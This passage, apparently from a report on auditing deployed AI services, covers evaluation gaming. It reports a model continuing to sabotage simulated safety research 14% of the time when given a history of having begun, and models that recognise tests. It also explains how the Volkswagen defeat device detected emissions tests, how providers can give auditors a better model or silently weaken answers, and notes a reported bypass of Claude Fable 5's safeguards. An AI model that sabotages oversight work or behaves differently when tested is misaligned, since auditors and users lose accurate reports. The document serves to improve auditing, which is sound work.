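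Whether such a set exists depends on the model's capacity, which is roughly its ability to fit arbitrary patterns of answers. If the auditor knows that the provider uses a simple linear rule, a modest number of answers can pin down most of the others. If the model can fit any pattern at all, the recorded answers put no constraint on the rest. For that extreme case, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that the parity gaps of two models that agree with the record can differ by as much as

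2 − (s₁ + s₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of all possible inputs from each group that the auditor has queried. A parity gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so a difference of 2 means that the audit rules out nothing. Querying 10% of the inputs from each group reduces the figure only to 1.8, and getting it down to 0.1 takes 95%. Since only the shares matter, no clever choice of queries can beat random sampling.

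Godinot and colleagues also measured this room for change in four families of models on three datasets. On the two larger datasets, the versions that predicted best left little room, so an honest provider's model may be fairly easy to audit. But a provider that chose the version hardest to audit would usually lose less than 1% in accuracy. Language models have far more capacity than the models in these experiments.

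Still, these are worst cases. A model could mathematically match the audit record and then immediately pay the claims of all men outside the audit and no women outside it, but this would be hard to run unnoticed. *Fairness Auditing* (2026), which derives similar limits, reports that the changes observed after audits were much smaller than the worst case. It also finds that the queries that best restrict later changes may not be representative, so the auditor gives up some protection against those changes to get an accurate estimate of the current gap.

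A list of past answers binds a provider only weakly. Binding the provider to the model itself would be much stronger, but requires cryptography or special hardware.

### Evidence from a second source

The remaining option is to find evidence that doesn't come through the audit interface. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2023) suggest comparing that interface with the one the public uses. If the two should match exactly, as with posts on a social network, a single discrepancy is enough to warrant suspicion. Usually the match is imperfect. A hiring platform's audit interface might list each applicant's gender, while its public form contains only a name, so the auditor has to guess the gender from the name.

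The auditor can allow for such errors by counting mismatches. If guesses from names are right 94.2% of the time, an honest platform should produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, and the chance of it producing 13 or more is below 5%. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used US income data to simulate an auditor with 750 queries and a platform that had changed just enough answers to appear fair. When the auditor used 127 of the queries for cross-checks, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

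The expected mismatch rate must come from an independent source, such as a census. If the platform supplies the rate, it can claim mismatches are common, which makes the ones caused by manipulation look normal. The comparison also fails if the platform recognises the auditor on its public site, so she still needs ordinary-looking accounts there. The same problem arises in tests of live services.

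An auditor who cannot observe the public service may still know what plausible answers look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) call this knowledge a prior, meaning the set of models she could reasonably expect to see. The prior has to be private, because a provider that knows the set can pick a model from it that also passes the fairness test, and the auditor will find nothing unusual.

One proposal is to build the auditor's prior from a private collection of examples with known correct labels. Changing answers to make two groups look equal tends to introduce mistakes, so a manipulated set of answers may contain more errors than a good model would make. The auditor flags the provider if its error rate is above a threshold, such as the error rate of the best model she can train herself.

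In experiments with celebrity photographs and US census data, this method worked well only when the task was easy. When the task was recognising whether someone was smiling, the disparity a provider could hide fell to zero as the audit grew towards 5,000 examples. On the other tasks, a provider could still hide some disparity however large the audit was. Honest models made mistakes on roughly 10% to 20% of examples, so a provider could hide deliberate changes among the ordinary errors. The method also can't detect manipulation if the correct labels show no disparity between the groups, because making the answers look fairer then doesn't move them any further from the labels.

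This seriously limits what the benefits certificate can show. A provider that wanted to pass an accuracy audit would give the auditor correct advice, which would match the labels perfectly. The auditor could become suspicious only if the answers were better than any known system could produce. To catch this kind of manipulation, she would need to compare the answers she was given with the advice claimants received.

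## Defeat devices in cars and in software services

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a manipulated test. Starting with the 2009 model year, the company sold cars in the United States that met the limit on nitrogen oxides (exhaust gases linked to respiratory illness) in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. Software in the cars detected the official test and ran the emission controls at full strength only during it. The manipulation came to light when outsiders compared the cars' test results with their behaviour in ordinary use.

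### A published test

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the US without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to a statement of facts that Volkswagen and the Justice Department agreed on, an application had to include results from the published federal test and a description and justification of every component that could turn the emission controls up or down.

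During the test, the car stands on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn, and follows a fixed speed profile. The main US cycle lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Because the conditions are public, any independent laboratory can repeat the test, and the carmaker knows exactly what the car will be doing at each second.

Volkswagen began designing a new diesel engine for the US market in 2006. According to the Justice Department's January 2017 press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the people responsible realised that they couldn't design an engine that would meet the stricter new emissions limits and still attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat the test with software.

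*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) analyses the engine-control code and explains how the software recognised a test. When the engine started, the car went into test mode if the temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges, as they were at nearly any start. The software then tracked the distance covered against the time elapsed. For each known test, it stored a lower and an upper limit on distance at every moment, forming a corridor. A car that had left each corridor at least once could not be on any of those tests, so the software switched to normal driving mode. Some later versions also checked the steering wheel, which hardly moves on a dynamometer.

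The driving corridors that kept a car in test mode could be narrow. In *Verification, Testing, and Runtime Monitoring of Automotive Exhaust Emissions*, Hermanns, Biewer and colleagues (2018) describe a 2013 Volkswagen that would leave test mode within three minutes if someone drove the European test cycle 5 km/h too slowly.

If the software mistook a test for ordinary driving, Volkswagen could have lost the certificate, whereas the opposite mistake only made the car run cleanly for a bit longer. But when parts began to fail around 2012, the company's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. In 2014, according to the Justice Department, they made the cars start in normal mode and added the steering-wheel check to recognise tests better. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that this update would improve durability and emissions.

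The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) issued certificates based on Volkswagen's applications. The laboratory figures in such a case can be genuine. They prove that the car can meet the limit on the test cycle, and the certificate extends that result to all other driving.

### Three cars on the road

The first evidence about driving outside the official test came from a West Virginia University study of diesel cars in normal use, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation. In their slides, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award for the study at about $69,000.

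For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted three cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five Californian routes, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads. CARB's laboratory also ran two of the cars through the official cycle. The limit for nitrogen oxides is about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

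| Car | Official cycle in the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on the mountain route |

Car A emitted half the limit in the laboratory and roughly 30 to 70 times that amount on the road.

Thompson and colleagues had ruled out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code, all had fairly low mileage, and the road tests began with warm engines, which should pollute less than cold ones. Car C also showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on most of these routes.

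That still left several possible causes. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, yet it was within the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Perhaps its emission controls worked poorly on hills and at changing speeds. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars. They had shown that two of the cars' certificates badly misdescribed their performance on these roads, but tailpipe measurements could not show why, or whether anyone had planned it. The report did not name the makers in its results. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015), from the university's news service, WVU Today, later identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens.

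CARB and EPA spent more than a year trying to find the cause. They tested the cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. The company answered with data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical problems. Contag and colleagues found the steering-wheel check in VW Passat software dated December 2014, when CARB was already investigating.

In September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices. EPA issued a notice of violation on September 18. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the notice covered about 482,000 cars, which emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard. The admission established the cause of the excess emissions, which the road study had left open. The criminal case then dealt with who had known what. Volkswagen pleaded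 guilty to three felonies in March 2017, and its US settlements and penalties came to about $20 billion.

### Reading the engine code

Contag and colleagues could examine the mechanism directly. They collected copies of the engine software from Volkswagen's repair portal and from enthusiasts who modify their cars. Their program searched these copies for code that checks one quantity against a lower and an upper curve, then compared those curves with the known test cycles.

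Contag and colleagues ran it on 963 software images and successfully analysed 924. Of these, 406 (44%) contained a potential defeat device. The settings had disabled all the test profiles in 73 of the 406, leaving 333 with at least one active profile. In at least 268 images, the test-mode signal could affect the system that recirculates exhaust gas to reduce nitrogen oxides, and they confirmed that it did in 247.

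The disabled profiles complicate software inspection. Bosch, the supplier, wrote the engine code, and carmakers adjusted it by changing stored values, so the same code could be harmless in one car and a defeat device in another. An inspector couldn't tell which without the settings for the particular model.

The search program would also have missed a timer that Contag and colleagues found when they examined the Fiat 500X by hand. They found no corridors in that car. It has a catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides and needs regular purging, which uses fuel. Its code contained two purging schedules, labelled "homologation cycle" (homologation is official approval) and "real driving". The homologation schedule could start a purge only during the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, which is about as long as an official test. Fiat Chrysler had said publicly that its diesel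 cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, and it had not acknowledged a defeat device when Contag and colleagues published.

Code analysis takes under two minutes per firmware image on average, and it can expose a mechanism that no emissions test would trigger. But it does not measure pollution, and this program could find only the kind of device it was written to detect. Contag and colleagues got most of the documents explaining the code from enthusiasts' websites and could not be completely certain that the documents were authentic, although key parts matched the software.

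### What the law counts as a defeat device

US rules start from a broader category, the auxiliary emission control device. This is any element of design that senses temperature, speed or any other parameter in order to change how the emission controls work. Modern engines need many of these. One becomes a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably be expected to meet in normal use. There are exceptions if:

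- the official test substantially includes those conditions;
- the vehicle needs the device as protection against damage or accident;
- the device does no more than starting the engine requires;
- the device applies only to emergency vehicles.

This definition does not mention intent or the ability to recognise a test. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that used a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, to fix stalling. The official test ran with the air conditioning off, so it missed the extra carbon monoxide. Contag and colleagues report that the company had to recall the cars and pay an $11 million fine. Fiat's timer is also suspect under this definition because trips longer than 27 minutes are normal use, even though a timer cannot detect whether the car is in a laboratory or on a motorway.

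The EU definition, in Article 3(10) of Regulation 715/2007, closely parallels the US one.

The exception for protecting the vehicle is the easiest to stretch. Emission controls strain other parts. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, cited by Contag and colleagues, the soot filter in Volkswagen's cars might have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, when the standard required 120,000. If ordinary wear counted as damage, a carmaker could fit parts too weak for the job and then switch off the controls to protect them. But an engine may need protection in extreme cold, and an outsider will struggle to tell whether a particular safeguard is necessary.

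That is why the duty to declare matters. The manufacturer has to describe and justify each auxiliary device in its application, and EPA can refuse the certificate. If a device is missing from the application, an inspector can establish a violation without arguing about engine wear. This only works if someone eventually looks for undeclared devices, since a manufacturer can leave them out, as Volkswagen did with its software in the applications it signed.

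### Tests the maker cannot predict

A week after the notice, EPA (2015) wrote to all manufacturers that it might add driving cycles and conditions from normal use to its standard tests to look for defeat devices. The letter did not list them. It also reminded manufacturers that they had to supply production cars on request, which makes it harder to submit a specially prepared one. On November 2, EPA issued a second notice, covering cars with larger engines that emitted up to nine times the standard. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that Volkswagen then disclosed that all its 3.0-litre diesels sold in the US since 2009 had the device. Volkswagen's civil settlement required the company to test its cars in use, with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

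Europe had started work on road testing before the scandal. ICCT (2014) compiled measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips, and most of its European data came from members of a working group that was already preparing to add road tests to the EU's approval process. In 2017 the EU replaced its laboratory test cycle with a more realistic one and phased in road tests alongside it.

A fixed distance corridor does little to help a carmaker cheat on a real road, because traffic makes every trip different and the driver has to steer. But a road test still needs rules about which trips count. A carmaker can read those rules, and conditions outside them remain untested. In the West Virginia study, car C was within the limit on four of the five routes, so a test without the mountain road would have missed its one large excess. Similarly, a 25-minute trip would not detect a timer set to 26 minutes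 and 40 seconds.

Hermanns and colleagues describe a way to use the published test itself against a cheat. If a car drives almost the same cycle, it should produce almost the same emissions. They call software "robustly clean" if, for a standard test input i, any other input i′ and their outputs o and o′,

d(i, i′) ≤ κ_in implies d(o, o′) ≤ κ_out

Here d is an agreed measure of distance, κ_in is how far the drive may depart from the test, and κ_out is how much the emissions may then change. The condition applies at each moment as long as the two drives have stayed close. If the software can respond in several ways, each response on one drive needs a close match on the other. The Volkswagen that left test mode when driven 5 km/h too slowly would probably fail. A device that changes the emissions only after a drive has departed from the test by more than κ_in would pass, because the definition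 doesn't cover such drives.

An auditor of the benefits assistant could apply this idea by rewording her prompts slightly or sending them from another account. If the error rate rises sharply, something other than the difficulty of the question is affecting the answers.

### Ferrara's definition for AI

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, carries the term over to AI. The definition compares two sets of inputs, those used in an evaluation and those from deployment, and has three conditions:

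1. *Discriminator.* Some measurable property of the input, π, is more or less common in the evaluation than in deployment.
2. *Concealed swap.* The system's outputs differ systematically depending on π, and neither the system nor its operator has declared this.
3. *Favourable gap.* The average score on the evaluation's stated criterion is higher in the evaluation than in deployment, by at least some positive amount Δ.

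Meta's use of a specially tuned Llama 4 Maverick on a chatbot leaderboard is one of Ferrara's examples.

Ferrara excludes a safety filter that openly refuses a dangerous request, because the operator has declared the filter and wants it to refuse real users too. That seems right for an ordinary filter, but Ferrara also excludes a model that states it is refusing because the request looks like a safety tester's probe. Such a model might still answer the same request from a real criminal, who writes less like a tester. An auditor who read the declaration would know about this risk, but a person relying on the certificate would still have a false picture of the service. US car rules are stricter because they require a manufacturer to justify a device as well as declare it.

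Ferrara also means to exclude ordinary distribution shift, where a system does worse because real inputs differ from the test's, on the grounds that no input property triggers the change. Taken literally, though, the three conditions include it. Suppose the benefits assistant uses one model for every language but is simply much worse in Polish, and the auditor tests only in English. Being in Polish is a measurable property that is more common in deployment than in the test. The answers differ depending on that property, and nobody has declared the difference. The error rate is lower in the test than in use, so the gap is favourable and all three conditions hold.

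Ferrara proposes a detection method that offers a better criterion. It keeps the task fixed and varies one suspected cue at a time, such as the wording, the account or signs of monitoring. If a question in Polish gets equally bad answers on the auditor's account and on a claimant's, the system is not reacting to the audit. The proposal is a research agenda with no reported trials, and the method can find only the cues that someone thinks to vary.

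Benchmark contamination is harder to classify. It happens when a model's training data include the test questions, so the model scores better on them than on new questions of the same kind. Ferrara counts this as a defeat device, with memorised questions as the discriminator. It also passes the fixed-task check if rewording the questions lowers the score. However, the developer may have copied the questions by accident, along with millions of other web pages.

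### Whether intent should matter

Ferrara's definition deliberately leaves out intent so that it can cover behaviour that arises in training. Of the 30 cases in the paper, 19 had no operator who installed the mechanism, and several involve models that recognise tests unaided. Hermanns and colleagues, by contrast, define "software doping" partly by intent, which separates it from a bug. Under their definition, the manufacturer has hidden a function that intentionally favours some party against the interests of the user or society.

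Leaving intent out of the definition makes sense for a certificate. A claimant who gets bad advice is no better off if the gap between test and service was an accident, and an auditor can measure that gap without investigating anyone's motives. The US definition for cars also leaves out intent. Intent became central when prosecutors charged Volkswagen with conspiracy.

The term "defeat device" is a problem because it implies wrongdoing. Ferrara chose it partly because it denotes a violation in law, and wants the same liability to apply to AI systems. In a car, people wrote the code and chose the settings, but when a model has picked up the behaviour in training, it is much less clear who is responsible. Ferrara leaves that legal question for later work. Applied to contamination, the definition puts a careless developer in the same category as Volkswagen. This makes it too broad as a basis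 for punishment, although it works reasonably well as a reason to withhold or qualify a certificate. An auditor could then report the gap first and treat its cause as a separate finding.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Meta deleted the scam ads that Japanese regulators were searching for in its Ad Library, like a carmaker cleaning the air only on the street where inspectors kept their instruments. Comparing the regulators' search results with a member of the public's would have shown no difference, because the ads were gone for everyone. To get around this, regulators would need search terms that the company couldn't predict, or a sample of the ads people had seen.

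The Volkswagen case applies best to a service whose provider can recognise the test and gains from passing it. An AI provider could treat every new account as a possible auditor and give it the best model for the first 1,000 requests, much as the Fiat's timer covered the first 27 minutes. An auditor who opened a new account and sent 1,000 prompts would see only the best model. The provider would need some extra computing for new customers.

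Auditing AI is in some ways easier than testing cars. Auditors can send thousands of requests from a desk, while the West Virginia team had to install instruments in each car and drive it across California. But exhaust is measured in physical units, and the excess was very large. Differences in advice are likely to be smaller, and detecting them requires grading the answers. If the benefits assistant is seriously wrong in 1% of its answers to auditors and 2% of its answers to claimants, samples of 1,000 answers from each side would contain, on average, 10 and 20 errors. Even if the true rates were equal, a difference that large would occur about one time in fifteen.

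The more basic difference is that a car is an object someone can buy. EPA could ask for a production model, and researchers could drive one wherever they liked. Volkswagen could alter a car after selling it, but only through a software update, and copies of older versions survived. Contag and colleagues examined software images dating back to 2009. The operator of an online service can change the model, the prompt or the routing between two requests, and can do so for a single account. The user keeps only the answers. If an auditor tests the benefits assistant in March and becomes suspicious in June, she cannot rerun the March version unless the operator has kept it and agrees to hand it over.

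## Wrappers and decoders between the model and the user

A service can be better or worse than a sound test of its model suggests, depending on the wrappers around the model and the decoders that turn its computation into text, images or sound.

### What a wrapper changes

The text that goes into the model is the easiest thing to change. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026, it found that the model had got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, updates to the system prompt on claude.ai, the company's chat site, largely fixed the problem. An audit of the bare model would therefore have understated the safety of the chat site. The same audit would have been about right for a benefits assistant that calls the model through the API, because those updates don't reach it. Anthropic's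 *System Card* (2026) for the September version, Mythos 5.1, again reports that safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests.

Earlier turns of a conversation are also part of the model's input. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Mythos 5 simulated work on AI safety research. When the model started from scratch, it never undermined the research. When the institute supplied a history in which the model had already begun to undermine it, the model continued 14% of the time. An app that shortens or rewrites the history before passing it to the model could plausibly change a safety score too.

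Other wrappers change which model answers, as a router does, or withhold or edit the answer afterwards, as an output filter does. The least visible ones change the model's internal state. A steering vector is a list of numbers the operator adds to the model's intermediate calculations to push its answers in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter. An inspector who checked the prompt log and the original weights file would find no trace of either.

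Operators disclose some wrappers but not others. Where they disclose a wrapper also affects what users learn. Anyone can learn from a system card that a safeguard exists, but a user needs an on-screen notice to know that it has just changed her answer.

### One set of weights, two services

Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners and Fable 5 to the public. It runs Fable 5 with extra classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests on restricted subjects such as hacking and biology. When a classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over and the user gets a notice.

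How often this happens depends heavily on what people ask. Anthropic published the figure for ordinary use in its launch post, and the others come from the system card.

| What the model was doing | How often the classifiers stepped in |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use, early data | Less than 5% of sessions |
| Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 20.9% of trials |
| Conversations designed to elicit misuse | Over half of transcripts |
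| ExploitBench, a set of hacking tasks | 407 of 410 episodes |

In practice, then, a hacker using Fable 5 gets Opus 4.8, while most users rarely do. Testing the bare weights would badly overstate the help a hacker could get from Fable. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 could run code of its choice on more than half of the ExploitBench targets. Anthropic also ran a smaller audit with the safeguards on, using about 440 sessions per model, and Fable 5 appeared harder to misuse overall than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had been about as easy to misuse as Opus with the safeguards off.

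The length of a test also matters. In the hacking tasks, the classifiers raised a flag after 27 turns on average, so a tester who stopped after ten might have seen only the stronger model. An auditor who credits a service for its safeguards should also try to get round them. The UK institute's testers found a way to get answers to single hacking questions within a few hours, although they could not reliably get the model to complete a long task.

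The same wrapper makes the service slightly worse at legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. If the trials that switched to Opus had simply earned Opus's average of 82.7%, Fable's score would have been

0.791 × 88% + 0.209 × 82.7% = 86.9%

The missing 2.6 points could mean that the flagged tasks were harder than average, or that changing models halfway through a task hurts performance. They could also be due to chance, since the test had 89 tasks with five attempts at each. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, the two services scored 80.3% and 80%, so a buyer who had seen only that result would have concluded that the safeguards did not reduce performance.

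By default, the API refuses a flagged request and states a reason. A developer can instead choose an automatic switch to another model, in which case Anthropic includes a record of the switch in the response it sends the developer. If the contractor behind the benefits assistant turned that option on and its software ignored the record, the claimant would get an answer from a different model with nothing on her screen to show it.

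### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it listed three restricted areas in the launch post: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). It promised to tell users whenever a safeguard in one of these areas sent them to Opus. The system card described a fourth safeguard, which covered requests about developing the most advanced language models and worked without notice. Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), posted the day after the launch, reproduces the original.

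Under this safeguard, Fable 5 kept answering but became less effective at the restricted work. Anthropic listed prompt changes, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning among the possible methods, and expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic reported in the system card that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, which suggests that it can be hard to confine an intervention inside a model to its target.

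Anthropic limited this work out of concern that Fable might speed up rival developers with weaker safety measures. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a technical limit would also restrict people who ignored the terms.

The reason for hiding the limit came out only after the protests. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic believed it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and launch sooner, with very few false alarms.

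This argument has some merit. Many automated attacks on safeguards send thousands of variations of a request and keep those that get through. Attackers can tell from a refusal message which variations failed, but a slightly worse answer reveals much less. However, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* also points out that the argument would apply at least as well to hacking, where Anthropic had chosen visible safeguards.

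The protests came within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they centred on one paragraph of a 319-page system card. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else who tried to do the same. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, even though they were sensitive, and called the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

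For auditing, the most important objection in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* is that silent safeguards hide false alarms. Users who see a mistaken refusal can complain, and their complaints help the company improve its classifiers. If they see only a mediocre answer, they can't tell whether the model is weak at the task, they were unlucky, or a safeguard misfired. Anthropic could also have widened the safeguard's scope, and outsiders couldn't have distinguished this from an ordinary decline in quality. AI safety researchers, whose tasks often resemble frontier development, couldn't tell whether the limits applied to them.

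Anthropic backed down almost immediately. It told Goldman it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and announced that it would now visibly route flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers, which suggests that the trade-off it had described was real.

Critics learned of the practice from Anthropic's own disclosure, not from a test. A test probably would not have found it soon, because the safeguard affected few organisations and outsiders had no unrestricted version of Fable for comparison.

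The safeguard wasn't a defeat device in the sense of the emissions cases. It reacted to the subject of a request, not to signs of a test, and the disclosure alone would exclude it from Ferrara's definition, which requires a concealed change. If Anthropic had left out the disclosure paragraph, the safeguard would look much more like a defeat device. Public programming tests would have shown Fable at full strength, and only Anthropic would have known that a few organisations received something weaker.

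The wrappers around Fable 5 kept changing after that. On June 12, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic later sent flagged biology requests to a newer model, Opus 5, according to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*. For a programmer using "Claude Fable 5" in July, a test from launch day may no longer have applied, even though the name was the same.

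### A specification for the whole system

Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published specification of how it wants its models to behave, asks Claude to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 matched or beat the best earlier Claude models on all 15 dimensions of adherence to the constitution. Such a result cannot rule out a wrapper that weakens the model's answers before they reach the user, even if the model itself cooperates perfectly.

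*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that companies should specify the behaviour of the system as well as the model. A company could declare that its existing specification applies equally to every deployment, or it could publish a separate "system spec" covering how the model and its wrappers behave together. Forethought also proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Companies would have to disclose any such intervention prominently, and an employee who discovered a hidden one would have good grounds to blow the whistle.

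These proposals respond to the worry that an operator could make an honest model less honest on one sensitive question, or make an impartial one favour a particular company. The operator could limit the change to a single demographic group, party or person, and reverse it soon afterwards. Governments could press companies to make such changes, as some have pressed social media companies over what people post.

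Forethought concedes that voluntary pledges of this kind give rather weak protection, and expects third-party verification to replace them eventually. A system spec would still help an auditor today because it would give her specific claims to test. If the spec for the benefits assistant stated that every claimant gets the same model, proof that one claimant got a different model would show a breach, though confirming that every claimant gets the same one would be far harder.

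A company also can't safely publish every detail of a safeguard, because a precise account of what triggers a classifier would help attackers avoid it. A reasonable compromise might be for the company to publish which subjects the safeguard covers and what happens when it fires, notify the affected user, and show the exact rules only to an auditor.

### The other Llama 4 Maverick

In the Fable episode, the same weights had different wrappers. Meta did roughly the reverse in April 2025, when it entered one model on LMArena's user-voted leaderboard and released another under nearly the same name. Ferrara recounts that the LMArena entry, "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental", briefly ranked second among all models tested.

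LMArena acknowledged the discrepancy within days. It said that Meta's interpretation of the submission policy had not matched what the site expected, published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, and announced policy changes to support fair and reproducible evaluation. Readers could use those comparisons to judge what kind of answer had won the votes, but finding out how the public model would have done required new votes on answers from that model.

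The votes may have been fair. They measured how well people liked the experimental model, and the mistake was to apply the result to another model that shared its name. The word "Experimental" was a partial disclosure, but someone who saw only "Llama 4 Maverick" and a high rank would not have known that it mattered.

Meta supplied LMArena with a separate model for its voters. Ferrara treats this as the clearest documented case of a system that changes its behaviour based on information outside the text of the question, in this case the route by which the question arrived. Meta didn't need software to recognise a test because the voters were the test. LMArena could have asked Meta to name the exact model it would release.

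### Sampling settings

An auditor can calculate how the temperature setting changes a model's choice of words. If a token has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, then at temperature T it has probability

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens that could come next. As T approaches zero, the decoder always picks the most likely token.

Suppose a test asks the benefits assistant two questions about reporting a new job, and each answer is correct if it says "must" and wrong if it says "needn't". The model gives "needn't" a probability of 10% on one question and 60% on the other, which is harder.

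| Temperature | Wrong on the easier question | Wrong on the harder question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 69% |
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 57% |

Auditors like temperature 0 because the results are easier to reproduce. But an auditor who used it on the easier question would see the right answer every time, while a service running at temperature 1 told one claimant in ten that she didn't have to report her job. On the harder question, temperature 0 would make the service look worse than it is, so no temperature is safest for every question.

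Some decoders also discard unlikely tokens. Suppose a decoder keeps only the likeliest tokens that together reach 95%, and this excludes a wrong word with a probability of 4%. The word can't appear during the audit, but if someone removes the cutoff afterward, it will appear in one answer in 25.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. A model that answers a dangerous request 1% of the time will usually pass a test in which the auditor sends the request once, but a user who presses "regenerate" 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

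Testers can make their results easier to apply by stating the settings they used. For most of its capability tests, Anthropic used the default sampling settings with maximum reasoning effort and averaged five attempts. The UK institute ran its tests of research sabotage at temperature 1. On Vending-Bench, a simulation in which the model manages a retail business, Fable 5 did best at high effort, a setting below the maximum, so someone who assumed that more reasoning always helps would have misjudged what users could get at other settings.

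The software that runs the test can also affect the score. Anthropic changed the program it uses for Terminal-Bench because the way the old one waited for commands to finish led to 2.7 times as many timeouts at one effort setting. Such timeouts make the score noisier and provide little information about the model. With the new program, Anthropic measured 83% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, measured 81% at the same reasoning setting. A two-point difference on 89 tasks could easily be due to chance.

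### Numerical precision

Storing weights at lower precision slightly changes a model's calculations, which matters most when two tokens are almost tied. Models give each token a score, then convert the scores into probabilities. For example, a full-precision model might score "must" at 8.04 and "needn't" at 7.98. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.04 and raises the second by 0.04, they become 8.00 and 8.02, and "needn't" becomes the more probable token.

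The change lowers the probability of "must" only from 51.5% to 49.5%, which hardly matters at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it flips the answer from always right to always wrong. Because each later token depends on the earlier ones, the model may then generate text that supports the wrong answer. An auditor therefore cannot test precision at one temperature and assume that the result holds at another.

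Average scores tend to hide these flips because rounding can fix some answers while it breaks others. For example, a full-precision assistant might make four serious errors in 1,000 answers, the most that would still certify a 1% ceiling. If the rounded version fixes two of them and makes eight new ones, accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points, from 99.6% to 99%, which would barely show on a general benchmark. But the ten errors raise the 95% upper limit on the error rate to 1.69%, so the certificate is no longer justified.

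If the auditor runs both versions on the same prompts, she can examine the ten changed answers to see what went wrong. She needs the provider's cooperation to do this, since outsiders seldom have both versions. Without that cooperation, she can only make sure to test the version that users get.

### Pictures, speech and the user's app

In many image generators, the main model produces a compressed description of a picture, and a separate network, also called a decoder, turns it into pixels and fills in fine detail. A picture may therefore pass a check on its compressed description and still have small print that is illegible or wrong. An operator can also replace the decoder and keep the main model. Judging the finished picture covers both the main model and the decoder, though checking which image generator a service runs is harder.

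Speech has the same weakness. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 produces only text, so an app built on it needs another component to produce a voice. Suppose the benefits office adds a telephone line and the assistant writes that a claimant must report her job by 04/03, meaning 4 March. A caseworker who reads the transcript will mark the answer correct. If the speech software reads dates in the American order, the claimant hears "April third" and reports her job a month late.

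The last conversion takes place in the user's app, which may be older or simpler than the one the auditor used. Web software often strips anything between angle brackets, because web pages use them for formatting commands. If the model writes "Tell us if you work <16 or >24 hours a week," a crude filter will delete everything from the first bracket to the second, and the claimant will read "Tell us if you work 24 hours a week." A claimant who works twelve hours a week would wrongly conclude that she has nothing to report, even though the model's output was correct and the caseworker made no mistake.

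More generally, an auditor who does not have the recipient's decoder may misread an output.

### Fine-tunes that pass ordinary tests

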